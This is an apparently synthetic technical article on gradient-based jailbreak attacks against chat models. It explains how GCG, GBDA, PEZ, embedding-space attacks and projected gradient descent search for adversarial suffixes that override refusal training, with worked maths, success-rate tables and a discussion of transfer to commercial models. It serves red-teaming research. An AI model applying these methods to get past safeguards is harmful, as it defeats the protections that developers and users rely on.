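# Projected gradient descent attacks on language models in relaxed token space

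## Attacking a language model by optimizing its prompt

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on a language model is an automatic search for a prompt that makes the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The search starts from arbitrary text, computes how likely the model is to begin a compliant answer, and alters the text to make that answer more likely. Until its last step, it works on weighted mixtures of word fragments, whereas most rival methods work on the fragments themselves. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* as a less computationally intensive alternative to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that swaps one fragment at a time and typically needs more than 100,000 runs of the model. They reported equally strong attacks in as little as a tenth of the time,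 though how well this claim holds depends considerably on how one measures an attack's strength.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A chat model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which includes much harmful material. Its developers then train it further, on examples and human preferences, to decline certain requests. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and refuses to carry it out. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this mechanism. People wrote the early ones by hand, for instance by putting the request inside a story.

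Developers also look for jailbreaks so that they can fix weaknesses before release, a practice called red-teaming. Human testers can try only a small fraction of what users might type, so automated red-teaming uses a program to search for jailbreaks.

PGD and GCG both assume white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model with public weights. Users of a commercial chatbot can only send prompts and read replies, so Geisler and colleagues note that their attack does not apply directly. However, prompts optimized on one model sometimes work on another. In the paper that introduced GCG, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimized prompts on open models and tried them on commercial ones. On GPT-3.5, 86.6% of the test requests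 succeeded with at least one of these prompts, compared with only 2.1% on Claude 2.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, such as common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. All tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which has about 65,000 entries for the Falcon models that Geisler and colleagues attacked. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To write a reply, it adds one token at a time and repeats the computation.

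Neural networks compute with vectors, so each token needs one. The simplest choice is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies it by an embedding matrix, a table of learned numbers with one row per token. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens and embeddings of length two. For token 3 the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

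The zeros cancel every row except the third, so the multiplication selects row 3. That row is the token's embedding, and it is the only information about the token that the rest of the network receives. Software usually looks the row up instead of multiplying, which gives the same result.

### The optimization problem

The model's input consists of a fixed part, $x'$, and an adversarial suffix, $\hat{x}$. The fixed part contains the request and any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The suffix follows the request, and the attack can choose its tokens freely; Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens. Optimizing the suffix requires a number that decreases as the suffix improves.

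Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative target, a fixed compliant opening sentence of the form "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply will probably carry on, an assumption that later work questioned. The restatement matters because, if the target were only "Sure", a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would score well without producing a harmful answer. They rejected using the probability of one complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers and there is no reason to insist on a particular one.

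Write the affirmative target as tokens $y_1,\dots,y_H$. The attack looks for the suffix with the smallest loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x})=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\,(y_i \mid x',\hat{x},y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

which is the cross-entropy of the target, that is, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. Sums of logarithms correspond to products, so the probability that the model produces the whole target exactly, the target probability, is $\exp(-\mathcal{L})$.

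Suppose a target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each computed with the earlier target tokens in place. The product is 0.36. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693, which add up to 1.022, and $\exp(-1.022)$ is again 0.36. Halving the loss to 0.511 would raise the target probability to 0.60. Some software reports the average loss per token, here 0.34, and one must multiply that by the number of tokens before taking the exponential. (The last step of the formula as Geisler and colleagues print it contains a stray minus sign; the version above is the correct one.)

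An attacker cannot try every suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20 free positions allow $32{,}000^{20}$ suffixes, or roughly $10^{90}$. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need $10^{81}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Even testing every possible replacement of a single token would take about 640,000 runs of the model for one improvement, which Zou and colleagues also considered infeasible. The attack therefore needs some indication of which changes are worth trying.

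### Why discrete tokens have a gradient

That indication comes from the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly. Neural-network software computes the whole list in one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as running the model a few times.

The loss has a gradient with respect to the prompt, even though tokens are discrete, because multiplication by the embedding matrix works for any vector of the right length, one-hot or not. In the toy vocabulary, the vector (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0) gives (1.5, 1), a point between the embeddings of tokens 2 and 3. No user could type this mixture, but the later layers process it like any other pair of numbers, and the loss can be computed as usual. The loss is therefore a function on a continuous space in which the real tokens are isolated points, and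 it has a gradient at those points too.

The slopes can be misleading. In a toy example, the loss $\tfrac12(h_1-1.5)^2+\tfrac12(h_2-2)^2$ replaces the rest of the network, where $(h_1,h_2)$ is the embedding at the one free position, which holds token 3. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is (0.5, −1, 0, −1.5). Subtracting the current token's entry from another token's entry gives a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if that other token replaced the current one.

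| Token | Embedding | Gradient entry | Estimated loss after swap | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.125 | 2.125 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.375 | 1.625 |
| 3 (current) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.875 | 3.625 |

Token 3 is the best replacement and token 4 is the worst, although the gradient estimate ranks token 4 first. The gradient is accurate close to the current point, but swapping a token moves far from it. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to list candidates, then runs the model on each candidate it samples from that list.

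### Small steps for pixels, large jumps for tokens

For images, following the gradient works very well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to make image classifiers err through changes too small to notice. At each step the attack computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises this loss, and then projects: any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. In symbols,

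$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ for the projection. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, so a pixel that always moves the same way reaches the limit after 30 steps and the projection holds it there. Undefended classifiers need far less. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, fooled a standard one in a median of three steps, each of them 1/255 of the brightness scale.

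Applying the same method directly to tokens fails. In the toy example, a step of size 0.1 against the gradient turns the one-hot vector of token 3 into (−0.05, 0.1, 1, 0.15). The corresponding embedding is (1.8, 1.25), and the loss falls from 0.625 to 0.33. But the final prompt must consist of real tokens, and the largest entry still belongs to token 3, so converting the vector back restores the old token and the old loss. Image files also round their values, to 256 levels of brightness, but neighbouring levels look almost alike and a classifier treats them similarly. A vocabulary has no such order, so tokens with neighbouring numbers need not be similar.

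The constraint also differs: an altered image must stay close enough to the original that a person wouldn't notice the change, while a suffix has no original to match and can be complete gibberish, as long as each position ends up holding one real token. A gradient descent attack on text therefore needs rules for how far the search can move from real tokens and how it returns to them.

### Three ways to measure success

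Studies of these attacks report success in three ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

Target probability is the most direct measure, since it is the training loss in another form. It can be computed without generating or interpreting a reply, which makes it convenient for comparing the speed of two attacks, but it covers only the opening sentence of the reply.

The other two measures are based on the model's reply. Each gives an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack counts as successful, but the criteria for success differ.

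The older way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases and record a success if none appear. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 such phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". The method therefore counts a compliant reply as a refusal if it mentions that something is illegal, and it can count a page of nonsense as a success. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model is allowed to generate can also shift the measured success rate by up to 30%. Geisler and colleagues used phrase matching for the success rates in their PGD paper.

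The third measure is a judge, a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is harmful. Its instructions embody a definition of harm, and definitions vary. The HarmBench judge, a version of Llama 2 13B with extra training for the task, counts a reply as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so a malicious program that does not run still qualifies. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know whether a reply would be of any use to an attacker. Their judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, both on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes

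$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is willing but empty.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the choice of scoring method matters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran GCG on 50 harmful requests against three open models and scored the replies using refusal phrases, a small trained classifier, and a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions.

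| GCG success rate | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

With 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between the first column and the others is large. The judge also passed 24% of Vicuna's replies to the plain requests, with no attack. By the judge's count, GCG therefore gained ten points on that model, while the first column shows 90%.

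The study had no human labels for these replies, so it cannot show which scorer is right. Souly and colleagues collected human labels for 1,361 replies to other jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, and the HarmBench judge by 0.01. This is strong evidence against phrase matching, but judges can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks, including GCG, and found that the judges' accuracy was close to chance. Another judge had already rated all of these replies harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right and kept the doubtful cases. Doubtful cases decide a close contest between two attacks, so a lead of a few points under a single judge may come from the judge's mistakes.

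## Greedy coordinate search and the first relaxations

GCG, the attack that PGD has to match, uses a suffix made of whole tokens at every stage of the search. This makes it reliable, but it also requires a lot of computation. Two older methods, GBDA and PEZ, use ordinary gradient descent instead and need far less computation per step, but they had almost no effect on chat models that refuse consistently.

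### How GCG improves a suffix

The search starts from a meaningless suffix, typically 20 exclamation marks. Zou and colleagues then repeat four operations 500 times.

1. Run the model on the request, the suffix and the affirmative target, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, one backward pass gives 640,000 slopes.
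2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. The 20 lists together contain 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random, pick a random token from that position's list, and change nothing else.
4. Run the model on every candidate, compute its exact loss, and adopt the candidate with the lowest.

The new suffix can be worse than the old one, because the published algorithm compares the 512 candidates only with one another. In the earlier four-token example, where the current token is 3, the gradient ranks tokens 4 and 2 highest. GCG would reject token 4 after checking it but would still adopt token 2, raising the loss from 0.625 to 1.625. An improvement is much easier to find with thousands of possible swaps, and in Zou and colleagues' experiments the loss fell quickly at first and then slowly.

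Most of this procedure already existed. HotFlip, from 2017, swapped in the token with the best slope without checking the result. AutoPrompt, from 2020, did check a set of candidates, but only at one position per step, chosen in advance. GCG draws its candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 candidates per step and tried to make two models output 100 harmful strings word for word. With Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%. AutoPrompt probably did worse because it wastes a step whenever the chosen position already holds a good token.

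### The cost of one request

The original GCG checks 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, which takes 256,000 candidate evaluations per request. The 500 gradient computations add very little to that. Other groups later built versions of GCG that need less compute.

Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes per request to attack a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, attacking one model with all 400 text behaviours in HarmBench takes about five and a half days. If the 20 minutes cover all 256,000 evaluations, the processor handles about 213 candidates per second, which is only possible because it evaluates many in parallel. The request comes before the suffix and is the same for every candidate, so software can also store and reuse the model's intermediate results for it. Mazeika and colleagues added this option for requests with a long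 context.

The steps must run one after another because each starts from the suffix the previous one produced. Each step changes at most one token, so 500 steps allow an average of 25 changes per position.

Searching for a single suffix that works on many requests spreads the computation across them. Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses over as many as 25 requests. Each step then takes up to 25 times as much computation, but the finished suffix can be attached to a new request without further search. On requests not used in the search, one suffix succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna 7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B. Mazeika and colleagues had less success with shared suffixes, which worked 20% of the time with Llama 2 7B on the 200 standard behaviours of HarmBench, which are self-contained requests. Suffixes that GCG optimized separately for each request succeeded 34.5% of the time.

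### Why the gradient misjudges whole tokens

The gradient misjudges swaps because it ignores how the loss curves. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token, $e'$ that of its replacement, and $d=e'-e$ the difference between them. The loss after the swap is

$$\mathcal{L}(e')=\mathcal{L}(e)+\nabla\mathcal{L}(e)\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd+\dots,$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how the slopes themselves change from place to place. The gradient supplies only the term $\nabla\mathcal{L}(e)\cdot d$. In the four-token example, the remaining error is exactly half the squared distance between the two embeddings. Token 2 lies at a distance of 2 from token 3, so its error is 2, which accounts for the difference between the estimated loss of −0.375 and the actual loss of 1.625. Token 4 lies at a distance of 3. Its error is 4.5, and the estimate of −0.875 turns into 3.625.

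In a real model the curvature varies from place to place, so there is no simple correction. The slopes at one position also depend on the tokens at every other position, so GCG recomputes them after every swap.

A mixture of tokens allows smaller steps than a whole-token swap. Suppose the position in the example holds token 3 with weight $1-s$ and token 4 with weight $s$. The loss is then $0.625-1.5s+4.5s^2$. It falls at first, as expected from the gradient, and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at $s=1/6$. This loss is lower than that of any of the four real tokens. Replacing token 3 with token 4 entirely would raise the loss.

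### The relaxation gap

In a relaxed prompt, each position holds non-negative token weights that sum to 1. Each step of gradient descent can adjust the weights at all 20 positions with one forward and one backward pass, whereas GCG needs 512 forward passes to change a single token. This could save a lot of computation, but the final prompt has to consist of real tokens. Discretization, the step that produces them, usually takes the token with the largest weight at each position. The resulting rise in loss is the relaxation gap. In the example above, discretization restores token 3 and its loss of 0.625, so the gap is 0.125.

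Because of the gap, the relaxed search can reach zero loss even when every discrete prompt has a higher loss. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens whose embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1, and the loss is $(e-0.5)^2$. If the second token has weight $w$, the mixture has the embedding $e=w$ and the loss $(w-0.5)^2$. Gradient descent finds $w=0.5$, where the loss is 0. But both real tokens have a loss of 0.25, so further optimization cannot produce a better discrete prompt.

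This problem is general. Every real prompt is also a relaxed prompt, with all its weight on a single token at each position. The lowest relaxed loss can therefore never be higher than the lowest real loss, but it can be much lower, so a low relaxed loss by itself is no evidence that a working prompt exists.

Discretization can also miss a good prompt when one exists. For example, a third token with embedding 0.4 would have a loss of only 0.01. But the equal mixture of the first two tokens would still have a loss of 0, so gradient descent would not move away from it. Discretization would then return one of those two tokens, with a loss of 0.25, because the third has no weight.

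Choosing the heaviest token at each position separately can also fail because it ignores which tokens work together. With two positions and the loss $(e_1+e_2-1)^2$, the loss is 0 if one position holds 0 and the other holds 1. A relaxed prompt with $w=0.6$ at both positions has a loss of only 0.04, but the heaviest token at each position is 1, and that pair has a loss of 1.

### GBDA: sampling mixtures that are nearly discrete

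One remedy is to give the model only mixtures close to real tokens. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) does this with the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which optimizes a score $\theta_j$ for every token $j$ at every position. A softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to 1. Randomly sampling from these probabilities gives a real token at each position.

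A random draw jumps from one token to another and has no slope, so GBDA replaces it during the search with a smooth imitation, the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_j=\frac{\exp\big((\theta_j+g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v\exp\big((\theta_v+g_v)/T\big)}.$$

Here $g_j$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. The model takes a mixture of embeddings with weights $\tilde{\pi}_j$, and the gradient of the resulting loss shows how to change the scores.

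For example, two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the noise is 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.95 and 0.05, which is almost a one-hot vector. A new draw of noise can give the second token the higher total, but over many draws the first token's is higher 73% of the time.

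In the example with embeddings 0 and 1, low temperatures remove the false solution with loss 0, because nearly all sampled mixtures lie close to one of the two tokens, where the loss is about 0.25. But a low temperature also weakens the gradient. At a temperature of 0.01, the second token's weight in the draw above is about $10^{-13}$, and a small change in the scores barely affects it. The temperature is thus a compromise between a small relaxation gap and a useful gradient.

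When the search ends, GBDA draws real texts from the optimized probabilities and tests them in turn until one works or it reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some draws fail even when the relaxed loss is very low. Geisler and colleagues add that although each sample is close to real tokens, nothing in the method makes the underlying probabilities settle on one token. If an attack needed the likelier token at each of 20 positions, and that token had probability 0.73 at every position, only about one draw in 500 would have all 20 right.

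Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to fool text classifiers, with extra terms in the loss to keep the altered text fluent and close in meaning to the original. For example, it reduced the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% at sorting news articles by topic. This is a much easier task than a jailbreak because any wrong topic counts as a success, whereas the affirmative target is a whole sentence that the model must produce token by token. Zou and colleagues suspect that attacks on chat models came late partly because earlier research on text focused on simpler problems like these.

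### PEZ: taking gradients only at real tokens

The other remedy is never to run the model on a mixture at all. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed PEZ to find short text prompts for image generators and classifiers, not to jailbreak chat models. It keeps one freely movable vector per position in the space of embeddings. At each step it finds the real token closest to each vector, runs the model on those tokens, and uses the resulting gradient to move the free vectors:

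$$P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(P'),$$

where $P$ stands for the free vectors, $P'$ for the nearest token embeddings and $\gamma$ for the step size. After the last step, PEZ returns the tokens closest to $P$.

PEZ keeps the free vectors between steps, so small steps add up until a different token becomes the closest. A method that rounds to real tokens after each step and continues from those tokens loses every step too small to reach a new one, and Wen and colleagues note that such searches can stagnate. The idea of keeping continuous vectors comes from research on neural networks whose weights may take only a few values, where training works better with a continuous copy of the weights.

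Since the model only processes real tokens, PEZ has no relaxation gap in the loss it computes. Its drawback is that it measures the slope at the nearest token but applies it to the free vector. For example, if the embeddings are still 0 and 1 but the loss is $(e-0.7)^2$, the second token is better, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.49. Suppose the free vector starts at 0.25 and the step size is 0.1. The nearest token is 0, where the slope is −1.4, so the vector moves to 0.39 and then to 0.53. The nearest token is now 1, where the slope is 0.6, so the vector moves back to 0.47. The search switches between the two tokens indefinitely, and the one it returns depends on when it stops.

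### Results on chat models

Zou and colleagues ran GBDA and PEZ for 500 steps from 16 random starting points per request and kept the best result. Neither method made Vicuna 7B or Llama 2 7B output any of the 100 harmful strings. On 100 harmful requests, where any real attempt to comply counted as a success, GBDA succeeded on 4% with Vicuna, PEZ on 11%, and GCG on 99%. With Llama 2, GBDA and PEZ succeeded on 0% and GCG on 56%.

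The methods in this comparison ran for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation. Sixteen searches of 500 steps need 8,000 gradient computations. If each of these takes as much computation as three or four runs of the model, GBDA and PEZ used roughly a tenth of what GCG used. More restarts might have helped them a little. But their losses on the harmful strings were between 2.3 and 5.0, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for GCG, and more computation alone would probably not have eliminated so large a difference.

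HarmBench tested the methods on more models in early 2024, using its own judge. The table shows success rates on the 200 standard behaviours for each attack and for plain requests without a suffix. The averages cover the 19 models on which Mazeika and colleagues ran all three attacks.

| Model | Plain request | GBDA | PEZ | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 16.3% | 18.2% | 90.0% |
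| Koala 7B | 49.5% | 73.4% | 61.2% | 82.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Average of 19 models | 29.6% | 34.0% | 32.2% | 69.1% |

GBDA and PEZ succeed only slightly more often than plain requests with no attack. On average, GBDA adds 4.4 percentage points and PEZ 2.6, while GCG adds 39.5. Their average success rates are still about half of GCG's because models often comply with plain requests. With Vicuna 7B, both methods did worse than no attack. The main exception in the table is Koala 7B, which complied with half of the plain requests anyway.

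These models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They explain why gradient descent seemed ineffective for jailbreaks when Geisler and colleagues returned to it. GBDA kept its mixtures close to real tokens during the search, and PEZ did not use mixtures, so the figures do not show that relaxed prompts were hard to optimize.

### Embedding-space attacks

Without the need to return to real tokens, the problem becomes very easy. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked models by optimizing the vectors that enter the network after the embedding matrix. They append a few free vectors to the embedded request and leave the model's weights unchanged. The loss is again the cross-entropy of an affirmative target, and each step changes all the vectors at once:

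$$e^{t+1}=e^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(e^{t})\big).$$

This is the update PGD uses on images, except that it moves against the gradient and has no projection, so the vectors can take any value. In the two-token example, a relaxed prompt can only produce embeddings between 0 and 1, but an embedding-space attack could also produce 7 or −3.

Schwinn and colleagues tested the embedding-space attack on HarmBench's standard behaviours, using the benchmark's judge. The attack succeeded on 100% of the requests with all five models in the main comparison and with Llama 3 70B. Two of the five had undergone circuit breaking, a form of training meant to make models resist attacks, and none of the real-text attacks the group tried had meaningful success against both. The embedding-space attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while the real-text attacks, which included GCG, took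 213 to 2,216 seconds, at least about 150 times as long.

The success rate is somewhat generous because Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's reply at 20 points during the optimization and counted a success if any reply was harmful. But the result does not depend only on repeated attempts at the same request. In a separate experiment, they optimized one set of vectors on half of the behaviours, and it succeeded on the other half 91.6% of the time with Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning the same model for 50 steps to remove its refusals reached 88.8%.

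These vectors are useful only to someone who runs the model on their own hardware and can insert them directly, bypassing the embedding matrix. A chatbot accepts only text, which cannot produce vectors that lie between or outside the rows of the matrix. Schwinn and colleagues found that replacing each vector with the nearest token gives prompts that do not work. Wen and colleagues mention that soft prompts, which are vectors of the same kind that developers train for harmless purposes, also become much worse when rounded to the nearest tokens.

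Schwinn and colleagues used an embedding-space attack to get Llama 2 to write jailbreaks, then asked it for 200 prompts for each behaviour not used in the optimization. They report a success rate of 43.6%, compared with 0% when they asked the model without the attack. This is an indirect way to get back to text, because the model wrote the prompts as ordinary sentences and the optimized vectors themselves were never converted to text.

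The 100% success rate therefore shows how easily these models comply when the input is unrestricted, but it is weak evidence about prompts a user could type. Geisler and colleagues likewise observed that effective relaxed prompts, made of token mixtures, are much easier to find than effective real ones. For this reason, PGD allows mixtures during the search, but uses two projections to keep them valid and limit how far they spread across the vocabulary.

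## How projected gradient descent searches over token mixtures

PGD repeats a loop thousands of times. Each pass takes a gradient step on the relaxed prompt, corrects the result with two projections, converts it into a prompt of real tokens and computes that prompt's loss. The next pass normally continues from the relaxed prompt, but the attack returns the real prompt with the lowest loss from any pass.

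Starting in 2019, several groups used PGD with similar relaxations to attack graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items. Attacks on these models also have to make all-or-nothing changes. Geisler and colleagues cite this work as a precedent and describe the entropy projection as their own addition.

### The loop in order

Let $X$ be a table with one row per free position and one column per vocabulary entry. Each row is a relaxed token, so its weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With 20 positions and Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, $X$ holds about 1.3 million numbers.

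1. Initialize $X$.
2. Run the model on the mixtures in $X$, compute the loss of the affirmative target, and compute the gradient $G$, which has one slope for every number in $X$.
3. Take a step against the gradient: $X \leftarrow X-\alpha G$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
4. Apply the simplex projection to each row, so that the row is a valid set of weights again.
5. Apply the entropy projection to each row, which moves weight towards the heavier tokens.
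6. Discretize: take the heaviest token in each row.
7. Run the model on these real tokens and compute their exact loss.
8. Store the real prompt if its loss is the lowest so far.

Operations 2 to 8 then repeat. When the time is up, the attack returns the stored prompt, so a longer run can never return a worse one.

The pseudocode initializes $X$ with the one-hot vectors of an existing prompt, but Geisler and colleagues used random starting points in their 2024 experiments. The free positions may also include some before the request, which the method treats the same way as the suffix.

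One PGD step requires two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, far less computation than a GCG step. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025), which runs both attacks with a judge's rating in place of the affirmative target, points out that a GCG step always changes the prompt, whereas the tokens with the most weight may all be the same after a PGD step. PGD therefore relies on many steps that each take little computation, most of which need not produce a new prompt.

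### One position worked by hand

In this example, the vocabulary has four tokens, one position has weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), the gradient at that position is (−3, −2, 0, 2), and the learning rate is 0.1. The table shows how the weights change during one pass. The Gini index in the last column measures how widely the weights are spread, and it is 0 for a one-hot vector.

| After | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum | Gini index |
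|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous pass | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Gradient step | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | |
| Simplex projection | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Entropy projection | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Discretization | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient step leaves the simplex in two ways, because one entry is negative and the sum is 1.3. The simplex projection repairs both.

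### Simplex projection

The simplex projection replaces a vector $s$ with the nearest point of the simplex, measured by ordinary straight-line distance. It subtracts the same threshold $\psi$ from every entry and sets whatever falls below zero to zero:

$$p_i=\max(s_i-\psi,\;0).$$

The threshold has to make the results sum to 1. If $\rho$ tokens keep a positive weight and $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ are the entries of $s$ in descending order, then

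$$\psi=\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{\rho}\mu_j-1\Big).$$

The only difficulty is finding $\rho$. Subtracting a constant preserves the order of the entries, so the tokens that keep some weight are the ones with the highest entries, and the algorithm can try one token, then two, and so on. It counts a token if its entry exceeds the threshold computed from the tokens up to and including that one. In the example, the threshold for one token is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and 0.9 exceeds it. For two tokens it is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and 0.5 exceeds it. For three it is (1.5 − 1)/3 = 0.167, and 0.1 does not exceed it, so token 3 gets no weight. So $\rho=2$ and $\psi=0.2$, and the result is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0).

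The February 2024 version of the PGD paper prints the threshold without the brackets, as the average of the top entries minus 1. In the example, this would be 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Subtracting −0.3 from each entry gives (1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1), which is not a set of weights because it sums to 2.5 instead of 1. The March 2025 revision and the pseudocode in the REINFORCE paper both include the brackets. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) gives the same formula for this operation, so the first version contains a misprint.

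In the example, token 3 loses its weight to tokens 1 and 2 even though its slope is 0, because their slopes are better. Only differences between slopes matter, since adding a constant to every entry of $s$ raises the threshold by the same amount and leaves the result unchanged.

Most of the computation in the projection goes to sorting the vocabulary, which has to happen at every position in every pass. This is still little computation compared with running a model with billions of parameters.

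### Why the projection produces exact zeros

GBDA instead computes its weights with a softmax. An ordinary softmax turns (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2) into (0.41, 0.27, 0.18, 0.14). No weight can be zero, because exponentials are always positive. A lower temperature makes the weights more peaked but, as *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) points out, never makes any of them exactly zero.

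The remaining weights do little harm with four tokens, but they add up with 65,000. If one token has a score of 10 and all the others have 0, the softmax gives that token a weight of only 25%, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and the other tokens contribute 1 each. The model would then receive an embedding made mostly of the other 64,999 tokens. The simplex projection gives a token all the weight once its entry exceeds every other entry by 1, regardless of vocabulary size.

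Both operations balance the same two aims, but they measure spread differently. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives them from a common formula, in which the weights maximize the average entry $p\cdot s$ plus a bonus for spreading. The softmax results from using Shannon entropy as the bonus, and the simplex projection from using half the Gini index:

$$\text{softmax}:\ \max_p\; p\cdot s-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{projection}:\ \max_p\; p\cdot s+\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

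Whether a token can end up with zero weight depends on how quickly the bonus grows when an unused token first gets weight. Under Shannon entropy, this rate grows without limit as the weight approaches zero, so even a very bad token gets a little weight. The rate is limited under the Gini index, so a bad enough token gets none. In the worked example, moving weight from token 1 to token 3 gains 0.1 per unit, which is token 3's entry, but loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 per unit, which is the threshold. The loss is larger than the gain, so token 3 stays at zero.

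The projection narrows the search. For one example prompt on Falcon 7B Instruct, Geisler and colleagues found that the average number of tokens with non-zero weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to about 10.

A token with zero weight can still come back, because PGD computes the gradient with respect to the weights themselves, which gives every token in the vocabulary a slope. If token 4 later had a slope of −5 and the others 0, a step of 0.1 from (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) would give (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.5), and the simplex projection would turn this into (0.63, 0.03, 0, 0.33). If the projection were instead built into the model as an extra layer and slopes were computed through it, gradient descent would not bring back any token at zero, because *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) shows that the slopes for all such tokens are then zero.

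### Entropy projection

After the simplex projection, the position in the example still holds a mixture of two tokens. The entropy projection concentrates such mixtures further. It uses the Gini index,

$$S(p)=1-\sum_i p_i^2,$$

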